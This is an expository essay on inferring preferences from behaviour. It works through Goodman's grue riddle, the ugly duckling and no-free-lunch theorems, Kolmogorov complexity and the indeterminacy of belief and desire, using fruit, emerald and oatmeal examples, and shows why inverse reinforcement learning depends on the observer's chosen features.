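# Inferring preferences from behaviour when no set of features is privileged

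## The question and a worked example

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what someone wants from what they choose. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, philosophers when they ask how one person can interpret another, and engineers when they train a robot from demonstrations because nobody can specify its goal exactly. All of them start from a finite record of choices and must describe the options before they can infer anything. Any such record fits many hypotheses about what the chooser wants, and which hypothesis looks simplest depends on the properties the observer uses to describe the options.

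Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the economists' version of the problem to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to rid economics of unobservable entities such as utility and work from choices alone. But in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict a person's choices in new situations. In philosophy, Donald Davidson called the attempt to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from actions "radical interpretation". According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, he thought it possible only if the interpreter assumes that the agent is at least partly rational. Machine-learning researchers have pursued a similar task since 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning.

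### The basic terms

A *preference* is a ranking of options by someone's wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, because they belong to an agent, and comparative, because they always set one thing against another. A *utility function* represents the ranking by numbers, with a higher number for a preferred option. In the classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, preferences over gambles determine the utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary. Thoma notes that theorists disagree on whether utility measures something real in the mind, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient way to write preferences down.

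Driving a car or cooking a meal takes many choices in sequence. For such tasks, a *reward function* gives a number for each state and action, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover the reward function from the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions usually fit the same policy.

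A *feature* is a property used to describe the options: sweet, imported, cheaper than a pound. A *feature basis* is a set of features that someone treats as basic and uses to define every other description. In robotics, the features appear explicitly in the mathematics. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which concerns robots that learn by asking people to compare options, writes the reward of a state x as R(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features of the state and w gives each feature a weight. The robot starts with a candidate set of features and learns the weights. Engineers may write the features by hand, learn them separately or take them from a language model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the choice of features as "critical" to the range of reward functions that a robot can learn.

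A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A *simplicity prior* gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions in a given language.

"Behaviour" can mean the choices a person has made or all the choices the person would make. Theorists represent the second with a *choice function*, a rule that gives, for every set of options, the ones the person would be willing to take. Even when there are only a few options, a record of actual choices may cover little of this function. Four kinds of fruit make eleven possible menus of at least two kinds, and a long record of purchases may come from only one of them.

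Before inferring what a person wants, an observer has to decide when two options count as the same option, which philosophers call *individuation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Erna, a dinner guest who can take either the last piece of fruit in the basket, which is an apple, or nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had been an orange as well. If the options are "apple" and "nothing", her choices break a standard rule of consistency, which says that removing an option she would not have taken anyway should not change her choice. If "the last piece of fruit" is a different option from "an apple with an orange beside it", the same choices break no rule.

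### Ten choices among local fruit

Suppose that fruit varies in only two respects, whether it is sweet (s) and whether it is imported (i). Let t be a third property, which a fruit has when exactly one of s and i holds.

| Fruit | s | i | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| local, sweet | yes | no | yes |
| local, not sweet | no | no | no |
| imported, sweet | yes | yes | no |
| imported, not sweet | no | yes | yes |

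An observer watches someone choose ten times between a sweet and an unsweet local fruit, and each time the person takes the sweet one. The hypotheses "wants s" and "wants t" both fit all ten choices, because the local fruits that have t are exactly the sweet ones. The two hypotheses predict different choices between imported fruits, where someone who wants s will take the sweet one and someone who wants t will take the unsweet one.

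Most people would choose "wants s" as the simpler hypothesis, but which hypothesis is simpler depends on which features we treat as basic. Suppose each hypothesis gets a prior weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>, where k is the number of basic features its statement mentions. If s and i are the basis, "wants s" mentions one feature and "wants t" mentions two, because "wants t" means "wants exactly one of s and i". But t and i can serve as the basis just as well. The table shows that a fruit is sweet when exactly one of t and i holds, so in this basis "wants s" mentions two features.

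| Hypothesis | Weight in the basis {s, i} | Weight in the basis {t, i} |
|---|---|---|
| "wants s" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| "wants t" | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Odds, s against t | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

The ten choices don't change these odds. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If the person never slips, the ten choices have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. If the person slips one time in ten, the probability is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, under both. The ratio is 1 either way, and it would still be 1 after ten thousand choices among local fruit. If these two hypotheses are the only candidates and the person never slips, an observer who starts from {s, i} assigns a probability of 2/3 to the sweet import, and one who starts from {t, i} assigns it 1/3.

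The objection that t is *gerrymandered*, an artificial feature nobody would think of except by way of s and i, works equally well in reverse. David Miller made this point in the 1970s with an example about weather, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on truthlikeness, the question of how close a false theory comes to the truth. In the example, the weather is either hot or not, rainy or not, and windy or not. It is "minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Suppose that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "not hot, rainy, windy" makes one mistake in the ordinary vocabulary and three in the new one, which uses "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan". A forecast of "not hot, not rainy, not windy" makes three mistakes in the ordinary vocabulary and one in the new one, so the choice of vocabulary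 reverses which forecast is closer to the truth. A speaker of the new vocabulary can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", which has the same form as our definition of "minnesotan". An objection to the new vocabulary, or to t, therefore needs some ground other than logic. People can taste sweetness but have to read a label to find out whether a fruit has t, and much of the dispute is over whether facts like this, about how people detect features, settle the matter.

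An observer who gives every ranking of the four kinds of fruit equal weight does not depend on any basis, but also learns nothing about which import is preferred. Ignoring ties, there are 24 rankings, and the ten choices rule out the 12 that place unsweet local fruit above sweet local fruit. Of the 12 that remain, six rank the sweet import above the unsweet one and six do the reverse. To predict anything beyond the record, an observer has to weight some rankings more heavily than others, and in the example the unequal weights come from the basis.

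The effect is stronger with the weighted sums that roboticists use. After seeing the ten choices, a robot whose features are s and i must put a positive weight on s. It will then predict the sweet import with certainty, because no weighting of s and i can represent a preference for t. A robot whose features are t and i will predict the unsweet import with the same certainty, because it cannot represent a preference for s.

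One could of course just offer the person some imported fruit. If the person slips one time in ten and takes the sweet import, that single choice multiplies the odds for "wants s" by nine, to 18 to 1 in one basis and 9 to 2 in the other. The two observers now agree about which hypothesis is likelier. But every finite record has something in common to all its cases, if only that they happened before today, and from that common property anyone can build a new rival in the way that t came from s and i. (This is the manoeuvre behind Nelson Goodman's "grue", the best-known puzzle about induction of this kind.)

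### Extrapolation, decomposition and content

The fruit example is about what the person will choose next. This is one of three things that a record of choices can leave undetermined, and the three are often confused in arguments about inferring preferences.

The *extrapolation* gap lies between the choices a person has made and those they would make in new cases. Beck quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel on the usual method for closing it, in which the analyst defines a family of utility functions over all the options, fits the parameters to the observed choices, and uses the fitted function to predict the rest. Choosing the family fixes the features before any fitting. How much this matters depends on where the predictions are used. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models of how behaviour relates to reward, the ambiguity in an inferred reward function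 is harmless in the environment where it was learned, but the function is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. A shop that sells only local fruit, for example, can stock its shelves equally well using either "wants s" or "wants t".

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls a version of this gap the value generalization problem, and he is fairly optimistic about it. He has never had occasion to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can tell that he would not want one there. People can tell because values hang together: a scorpion threatens health, and nearly everyone values health. He computes the value of an outcome as its own intrinsic value plus the difference that it makes to the chances of other things the person values. This is persuasive for scorpions. It does presuppose a list of those other things, under descriptions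 such as "health" and "bodily integrity", and an observer who worked with stranger descriptions could apply the same formula and get stranger results.

The *decomposition* gap concerns which choices express wants and which are errors. Suppose the person in the shop now faces two imported fruits and takes the unsweet one. They may want t, or they may have wanted a sweet fruit and picked badly. Errors need not be rare or random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of someone who is still finding out which films they like, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to divide it into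 a planner and a reward function. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an observer who knows the policy perfectly is left with many possible divisions, some of which reverse the person's wants.

The *content* gap concerns the beliefs and desires behind a choice. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Beck borrows from Thoma the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. An observer could also treat the false belief in either case as an error by the planner, so decomposition and content overlap. They do not overlap when nobody makes a mistake. For example, two customers would both choose the sweet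 fruit from every menu in a shop, but one wants sweetness while the other wants ripeness and believes, correctly, that in this shop the sweet fruit is the ripe fruit. An observer could not tell from their choices in the shop which customer wants which.

How many of these gaps are real depends on what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences and beliefs only redescribes people's dispositions to behave, while mentalists hold that it refers to phenomena as real as electrons. A strict behaviourist can say that the two customers have the same preference, and can decline to sort choices into wants and errors. The philosopher Guala rejects both views and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs, which leaves at least part of the content gap in place. The extrapolation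 gap remains on all three views, because a disposition covers choices the person has not yet made.

### Where the features might come from

Must the features come from outside the data, and if so, from where? There are five main answers.

The most hopeful answer is that a learner with enough varied data and a general bias towards simplicity will find suitable features without outside help. Metaphysical realists reply that some properties are genuine features of the world and others are mere constructions, so a basis can be *privileged*, meaning that there is a reason beyond habit or convenience to use it rather than its rivals. Others look to the chooser's psychology, as in Philip Pettit's rule, described by Thoma, that two outcomes differ only if they differ in some quality the agent cares about. A fourth answer is that someone has to supply value judgements. John Broome counts two outcomes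 as distinct only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other, and Armstrong and Mindermann hold that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation cannot provide. The deflationary answer is that there is nothing further to find, since a preference is a pattern in choice. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends a version of this view that uses mental states only to settle which options the person is choosing between.

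## Why evidence favours hypotheses only relative to chosen properties

The two observers in the fruit shop saw the same ten choices and measured simplicity by the same rule. They disagreed about imports only because they started from different basic features. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have each found versions of this problem outside the study of preferences. The best known is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

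### Grue and bleen

David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that past regularities give no guarantee about the future. Goodman did not try to answer him. Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* that Goodman thought induction needs no better justification than deduction has. We accept the rules and the inferences we make because they fit each other. The remaining task was to write down the rules of induction. A natural first attempt is that a generalisation gains support from its instances, so each green emerald supports "all emeralds are green".

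Goodman invented a word that makes trouble for this rule. Pick some future date T. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. By the proposed rule they support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after T will be blue. (No emerald has to change colour for this to be true. A grue emerald examined before T is green and can stay green for ever.)

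Whether "grue" or "green" has to be defined with a date depends on which colour words a speaker starts with. Goodman used a second word, *bleen*, to show this in reply to the objection that only "grue" refers to a date. A thing is bleen if it is examined before T and blue, or not examined before T and green. Someone who had learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before T and grue, or not examined before T and bleen". Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, identifies this symmetry as what is new in the riddle. Hume already knew that a pattern can continue in more than one way. Goodman added an argument that no formal rule can pick out the right continuation, because any formal reason to favour "green" has a counterpart that favours "grue".

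A ban on predicates that mention time would have to specify which mentions count. If it covers only words that visibly contain a date, it allows "grue". If it covers every word that could be defined using a date, it covers every predicate, as Speaks notes. One could instead ban words whose definition from the basic vocabulary mentions a date, but then speakers who start with "green" and speakers who start with "grue" would ban each other's words. The ban would also exclude hypotheses that people have good reason to consider. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, mentions scientists who ask whether a device malfunctioned on a particular day. Preferences can also depend on time, since many people want soup in winter and salad in summer.

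The ban would not help with the fruit example either, because it involves no dates. A fruit has t when it is both sweet and local, or neither. Among things that are either green or blue, a thing is grue when it is green and examined before T, or blue and not examined before T. The two definitions have the same form, with "sweet" in place of "green" and "local" in place of "examined before T".

A subtler objection is that two green things look the same when one is examined before T and the other after, while two grue things do not. Norton shows that this fails as a formal objection, because a speaker of "grue" can define a relation that holds between grue things just as "looks the same" holds between green things, and can object that green things examined on either side of T lack it. The objector then has to say why our relation is the real one, which was the original question.

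Norton thinks that the symmetry defeats the riddle. He compares it with physics, where adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the numbers but not the motions of planets and stones. Physicists treat both descriptions as describing one field. If someone rewrote the whole of science in terms of grue and its relatives, we would likewise have strong reason to treat the result as our own science in another notation. Any remaining difference would lie in facts that nobody could express. If the rewriting covers less than the whole of science, facts outside it can break the tie, such as facts about the minerals that colour emeralds. On this view, Goodman refuted only those accounts of induction that cannot use such facts, including the bare rule about instances.

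This seems right as far as it goes. The observers in the fruit shop expect different choices from the same shelf of imports, so their hypotheses differ in more than notation. To settle their disagreement, they would have to argue from facts outside the table, such as how tongues respond to sugar. But such a fact bears on the next choice only if tongues will respond to imports as they did to local fruit, and that generalisation also has a gerrymandered rival. Norton leaves the question of how outside facts settle the matter to the older problem of induction.

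### The riddle in terms of probability

The riddle can also be put in terms of Bayes' rule. Until T, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give every observation the same probability, so, as with the ten choices of fruit, only the priors separate them. (Some replies dispute the equality by asking how the emeralds came to be examined.)

Each grue-like hypothesis is refuted if its date passes and the emeralds are still green, so evidence may seem to count against such hypotheses. Suppose someone examines one emerald a day, starting on day 1. An observer whose basic words are "green" and "blue" gives "all green" a probability of 1/2. She spreads the other half over the hypotheses "green until day k, and blue from day k on", with 1/4 for k = 1, 1/8 for k = 2, and so on. Ten green emeralds refute every hypothesis with a change on or before day 10. The remaining grue-like hypotheses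 had a combined initial probability of 1/2048, so the probability of "all green" rises from 1/2 to 1024/1025.

A second observer has "grue" and "bleen" as his basic words, with T at the start of day 21. He follows the same recipe, giving 1/2 to "all grue" and spreading the rest over "grue until day k, and bleen from day k on". The ten emeralds were all grue, so his arithmetic is the same, and he gives "all grue" a probability of 1024/1025. Both observers are almost certain that the emerald on day 11 will be green. For day 21, the first is almost certain of green and the second is almost certain of blue.

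On day 21, one of the two observers will turn out to be wrong. That will settle their dispute, but a third observer may have set T at day 1,000, and any finite record leaves later dates unobserved. The same problem arises with purchases instead of emeralds. Ten days of buying sweet fruit fit both "wants sweet fruit" and "wants sweet fruit until day 21 and unsweet fruit afterwards". How unlikely the second want seems depends on the words the observer uses to state it.

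### The ugly duckling theorem

An observer cannot avoid choosing a vocabulary by relying on similarity, because similarity also depends on which properties count. Someone who expects unexamined emeralds to be like examined ones in further respects, or a sweet import to be like a sweet local fruit, is already giving some properties more weight than others. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which dates from 1969 and is named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, shows that if all properties count equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats this puzzle and grue as two cases of the same kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

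The proof works by counting. Take n distinguishable things, and treat a property as the set of things that have it. Each thing is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible properties. Two things agree on a property if both have it or both lack it. For each way of assigning the property to the other n − 2 things, there are four ways of assigning it to these two, and they agree in two of the four. Every pair therefore agrees on 2 × 2<sup>n−2</sup> = 2<sup>n−1</sup> properties, which is half of the total.

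With two swans, A and B, and a duckling, there are eight properties.

| Things that have the property | Do A and B agree? | Do A and the duckling agree? | Do B and the duckling agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes |
| A | no | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | no |
| the duckling | yes | no | no |
| A and B | yes | no | no |
| A and the duckling | no | yes | no |
| B and the duckling | no | no | yes |
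| all three | yes | yes | yes |
| **Number of agreements** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B share the property in the fifth row, being a swan. But this similarity is offset by the property in the sixth row, which A shares with the duckling.

There are 16 properties for the four kinds of fruit, and any two kinds agree on eight. Some pairs are therefore more similar than others only if some properties count for more than others. If only s and i count, local sweet fruit agrees with the sweet import on one property and with the unsweet import on none. If only t and i count, the reverse is true. An observer who expects people to like whatever resembles what they already like will therefore make opposite predictions from the two bases.

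A more flexible method gives every property a weight and measures similarity by adding up the weights of the properties on which two things agree. With weights on s, i and t, the sweet import resembles local sweet fruit more than the unsweet import does exactly when s weighs more than t. Some things are now more similar than others, but only because somebody has chosen the weights. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the related point that plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many properties, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, weighing less than 10,001 kilograms and not hearing well. In 1993 Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner added that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes have enough weight, and that the weights people give vary with the context and the task. People's judgements of similarity therefore already depend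 on a choice of features, so they can't simply replace that choice.

The proof assumes that every set of things is a property, including the set of swan A and the duckling, and that all these properties count equally. A philosopher who thinks that only some sets correspond to real properties can accept the arithmetic but deny that it has anything to do with similarity.

### No free lunch

A similar result holds for prediction. If each of the 2<sup>n</sup> sets just counted is equally likely to be the set of things a person likes, then learning that the person likes swan A leaves the probability that they like swan B at 1/2, because half of the sets that contain A also contain B. The observer who gave all 24 rankings of fruit equal weight likewise learned nothing about the imports.

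The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning generalise this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is tasty or not, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possibilities for which kinds are tasty. Suppose a learner has tried the four cold kinds and the two hot, dull kinds, and found none of them tasty. Only the two hot, bright kinds are untried, so four of the 256 possibilities fit what the learner has observed. The table gives the share of the two untried kinds that each possible prediction gets wrong.

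| Prediction: which of the two is tasty | Truth: neither | Truth: only the reeking one | Truth: only the other one | Truth: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| only the reeking one | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| only the other one | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every row averages 1/2. With m yes-or-no features there are 2<sup>m</sup> kinds of bowl and 2 to the power 2<sup>m</sup> possible truths. More generally, if we average uniformly over all these truths, any learner (a rule that takes a record and returns a prediction) gets half of the untried cases wrong, whatever the record. *Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, explains the result by noting that each training example fixes the answer for one kind and leaves the others free.

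In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) reviews the theorems he began publishing in the 1990s and illustrates them with two scientists. Both test the same set of favourite learning methods by *cross-validation*, which means fitting a method to part of the data and checking it on the rest. One scientist then uses the method that did best in the test, and the other uses the one that did worst. Under a uniform average over possible truths, their predictions about new cases are equally good. Wolpert says that he cannot imagine any scientist preferring the second approach, but also that nobody has managed to formalise the assumption about the world that makes the first one better.

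Critics replied that the uniform average assumes the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who describe a world with uniformly random answers as one in which learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly there. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already discussed the corresponding assignment of probabilities in 1950 and rejected it because it never lets experience influence expectations. A uniform average over truths is itself a very strong prior. Wolpert answers that he uses it as a tool, without believing in it, to show that a learner's success always depends on how well the learner matches the actual distribution of problems. He also proves a version that averages over all possible distributions, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the same worry applies to that average.

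A different prior does allow learning, but it again requires a choice of properties. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to each *number* of tasty kinds from zero to eight and, for each number, equal probability to every combination of kinds. This prior leads to Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of a success after n trials with k successes is (k + 1)/(n + 2). None of the six kinds tested was tasty, so the next kind has a 1/8 probability of being tasty.

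A second learner applies the same rule to the word "tastyish", which describes a bowl that is either cold and tasty or hot and not tasty. The four cold kinds were not tastyish, and the two hot, dull ones were. The next kind is hot, so if it is tastyish it is not tasty, and the rule gives this a probability of (2 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 3/8. The two learners have the same record and the same rule, and each treats all eight kinds alike, but the first gives "not tasty" a probability of 7/8 and the second gives it 3/8.

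Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker theorem that needs no average. Any learner that works from the data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So every such learner needs an *inductive bias*, a leaning towards some hypotheses that does not come from the data. They argue that our standard methods can still be justified, because most of these methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which is a class of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies. One standard method picks the hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest errors on the data, and learning theory can show that this method does well compared with the best hypothesis in the class. That is a reason to prefer it to a method that picks the hypothesis with the most errors. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) extends this argument to simplicity, concluding that there is a justification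 for using a simple class, but only relative to the model one has chosen.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes the main point about inferring preferences. The robot with features s and i and the one with t and i can each have a guarantee relative to the hypotheses it can represent. Such guarantees usually cover new cases from the same source as the old ones, so neither guarantee helps us choose between the robots when the imports arrive.

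### Simplicity and the choice of language

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, use the theory of program length to argue for a universal bias towards simplicity that would let an algorithm succeed in every interesting domain. Wolpert replies that work of this kind assumes a prior that favours hypotheses with short programs and then shows that some learners do better under it, which he says is entirely consistent with his theorems. Both sides can be right, and the question is then whether a program's shortness depends on the choice of language.

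It does in small cases, as the fruit showed. *Limitations* gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, x, y and z. A learner using these variables needs a large decision tree to represent "an odd number of them are true", but another set of variables for the same eight possibilities can represent it with a single letter. The textbook treats this as a minor problem, since languages have evolved to be useful and engineers choose representations in which simple hypotheses tend to work. Some algorithms learn well from images stored as grids of pixels but may fail on the same images in a format that sharpens gradually as it downloads.

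Counting hypotheses works no better than counting variables. Albert Einstein said that science aims to cover the most facts with the fewest hypotheses. But Scorzato notes that anyone can introduce a symbol Ξ that combines all of a theory's laws, and then state the theory as the single hypothesis Ξ = 0. He thinks a requirement on what scientists can measure directly would rule out such symbols, though he reports that no solution to Goodman's riddle is widely accepted.

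Mathematicians have a more general measure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text x, relative to a computer U, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. Write it K<sub>U</sub>(x). A computer is *universal* if it can imitate every other computer when given a suitable interpreter. The *invariance theorem* says that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every text x,

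|K<sub>U</sub>(x) − K<sub>V</sub>(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U's language. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program that prints x on V gives a program that prints x on U. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

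The theorem shows that the choice of language hardly matters for very long texts, since a fixed number of bits becomes a negligible share of the total. But it puts no limit on c. To see this, let U be any universal computer, h a text that states the grue hypothesis, and m any number. Build a computer V that prints h whenever its program begins with 0. If the program begins with m ones, V ignores them and runs the rest as U would. V can do everything U can, so it is universal too. On V the grue hypothesis has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other text is m bits higher than on U. A prior that gives each text x a weight of 2<sup>−K(x)</sup> therefore gives grue at least 2<sup>m−1</sup> times the weight of green.

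A few dozen informative choices can overcome even a bias of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, which is about 10<sup>30</sup> to 1. In the fruit shop, each choice between imports shifts the odds by a factor of nine, so 32 choices that all point the same way are enough. Choices among local fruit don't shift the odds, however many there are. Observation can therefore easily correct a bad choice of language, but only where observers can see informative choices.

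V looks like a cheat, and we would like a principled way to exclude it. Müller looks for one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starting from the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to imitate. He models universal computers imitating one another at random as a *Markov process*, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current state. If the process had a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that further steps leave unchanged, each computer's probability would measure how natural it is, and nobody would have to choose a starting language.

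Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal computers. He gives the failure a physical interpretation, which he takes to suggest, but does not prove, that every other attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail too. He also finds that stationary probabilities can exist for some restricted classes of computers and may remove part of the dependence on the machine, but this helps only someone who already has a reason to choose that class.

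### What the results assume

The four results have different premises, though they are often cited together as if they were one theorem. Goodman's argument uses no probabilities or averages. It needs only two vocabularies that can define each other in the same way, and it applies to any rule that depends only on the form of a hypothesis. Watanabe counts all sets of things as properties with equal standing. The original no-free-lunch theorems average over all truths equally, while the weaker version from Sterkenburg and Grünwald requires only that every truth be possible. The invariance theorem is a positive result that limits how far two languages can disagree, and the only difficulty is the size of the constant in that limit.

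The uniform prior appears in this literature because a learner must adopt it if they refuse to favour any description of the oatmeal over its gerrymandered rewritings. One such rewriting swaps "tasty" and "not tasty" for a single kind of bowl and leaves the other seven kinds alone. If none of the eight possible swaps changes the learner's prior, any two truths that differ in one kind must have the same probability. Any of the 256 truths can be turned into any other by at most eight swaps, so all 256 must have the same probability, and we have seen that a learner with this prior learns nothing.

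Some hypotheses may still be more reasonable than others. Goodman always accepted that "green" is *projectible*, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, and that "grue" is not. He tried to explain the difference by entrenchment, the record of how people have used a word in past predictions. The theorems don't rule out a good explanation. They rest on the premise that the competing properties are on a par, either in logical form or in the weight they receive. Someone who has an independent reason to prefer some properties can reject that premise and still accept the mathematics.

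If someone who buys fruit thinks of it as sweet or not sweet, that seems a good reason to use s rather than t. But the record of purchases does not show how buyers think about fruit, so the observer has to infer this from their behaviour, along with what they want.

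## How the same choices fit many beliefs, desires and errors

A buyer's choices depend on both beliefs and desires, so the observer in the fruit shop has to work out both together. The most general form of the content gap is that choices never settle both, as the philosopher David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). His conclusion holds even if the person is perfectly rational and the observer knows what the person would do under any evidence.

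### Moving probability and value within a cell

Lewis's argument is very compressed. Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, writes out the steps. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Schwarz follows Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and gives the person a probability C(w) and a value V(w) for each world w. An act is the set of worlds in which the person performs it. Its expected utility is the average value of those worlds, weighted by their probability given the act:

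EU(A) = Σ<sub>w</sub> C(w | A) V(w).

Now sort the worlds into *cells*, putting two worlds in the same cell if the person performs exactly the same acts in both. Schwarz assumes that a full description of what someone does leaves open what colour unobserved emeralds are. Each cell then contains some worlds where these emeralds are green and some where they are blue. The expected utility of an act can also be calculated cell by cell:

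EU(A) = Σ<sub>S</sub> C(S | A) × (average value of the worlds in cell S).

This formula uses only a cell's probability and average value. An interpreter can therefore redistribute probability and value among the worlds inside a cell without changing any act's expected utility, as long as those two quantities stay the same.

Suppose Karl, Lewis's name for the person being interpreted, can buy or decline a plot of land with emeralds buried too deep for anyone to reach. Each act has its own cell, which contains a green world and a blue world. The table gives three interpretations of Karl, listing each world's probability and then its value.

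| | Thinks green likely, wants green | Certain of blue | Thinks blue likely, wants blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, emeralds green | 0.4, value 10 | 0, any value | 0.1, value 0 |
| Buys, emeralds blue | 0.1, value 0 | 0.5, value 8 | 0.4, value 10 |
| Declines, emeralds green | 0.4, value 5 | 0, any value | 0.1, value 5 |
| Declines, emeralds blue | 0.1, value 5 | 0.5, value 5 | 0.4, value 5 |
| **Expected utility of buying** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
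| **Expected utility of declining** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the left-hand column, for example, the expected utility of buying is (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8. Karl buys the land on all three interpretations. The same method also produces an interpretation in which he is certain that the emeralds are green, and another in which he is certain that they are purple.

Schwarz thinks that these interpretations differ in more than notation, because expecting blue emeralds is not the same attitude as expecting green ones. Norton, however, suspects that a whole science rewritten in terms of grue would differ from the original only in notation. Schwarz contrasts the emerald case with an argument by Robert Stalnaker, in which Alice and Bob trade places while everything else stays the same. Whether anyone's beliefs distinguish between two such worlds is controversial, so an ambiguity between them may be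 harmless.

Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives a fuller version in which Karl also learns. Elliott makes the cells small enough that no possible stream of sights and sounds distinguishes two worlds in the same cell. New evidence then changes the probabilities of whole cells but not the proportions within them, so the interpretations still predict the same choices. This step assumes that Karl's basic values stay fixed. If they changed depending on his beliefs, the interpretations could predict different choices. For example, someone who believes that he is in a loving relationship may come to care more about his partner's welfare than someone who doubts it. Elliott doubts that values change systematically enough to remove the ambiguity.

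An interpreter might also try to match beliefs and values to separate parts of Karl's physical state, and ask how he would choose if he kept his beliefs but had other values. This test rules out some rival interpretations. For example, if we combine the beliefs in the middle column of the table with the values in the left-hand column, the expected utility of buying falls to 0 and Karl declines. But the test cannot distinguish the left-hand column from the right-hand one, which swaps green and blue throughout. Any change to Karl's values on one of these interpretations has a counterpart on the other, with green and blue swapped, that leads to the same choices.

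To narrow down the many beliefs and desires that fit the same behaviour, Lewis himself proposed that some contents are more eligible than others to be what a person believes or wants, regardless of how the person behaves.

### What the representation theorems assume

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Leonard Savage (1954) proved *representation theorems* that seem to contradict Lewis. These theorems show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one assignment of probabilities and one of utilities (up to the choice of zero and unit) fit them.

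The method relies on bets. If Karl can choose between a bet that pays a prize if the buried emeralds are green and one that pays the same prize if they are blue, and he takes the bet on green, he must think green more likely. The table of Karl's choices contained no such bets. If they count as possible acts, a full description of what Karl does, including what he is sure to receive, can determine the colour of the emeralds. With enough such acts, every cell contains a single world, so an interpreter can no longer rearrange anything within a cell.

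Savage ensures that there are enough acts by taking a set of states and a set of outcomes as given and counting every function from states to outcomes as an act. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion acts. Some of these are *constant acts*, which lead to the same outcome in every state.

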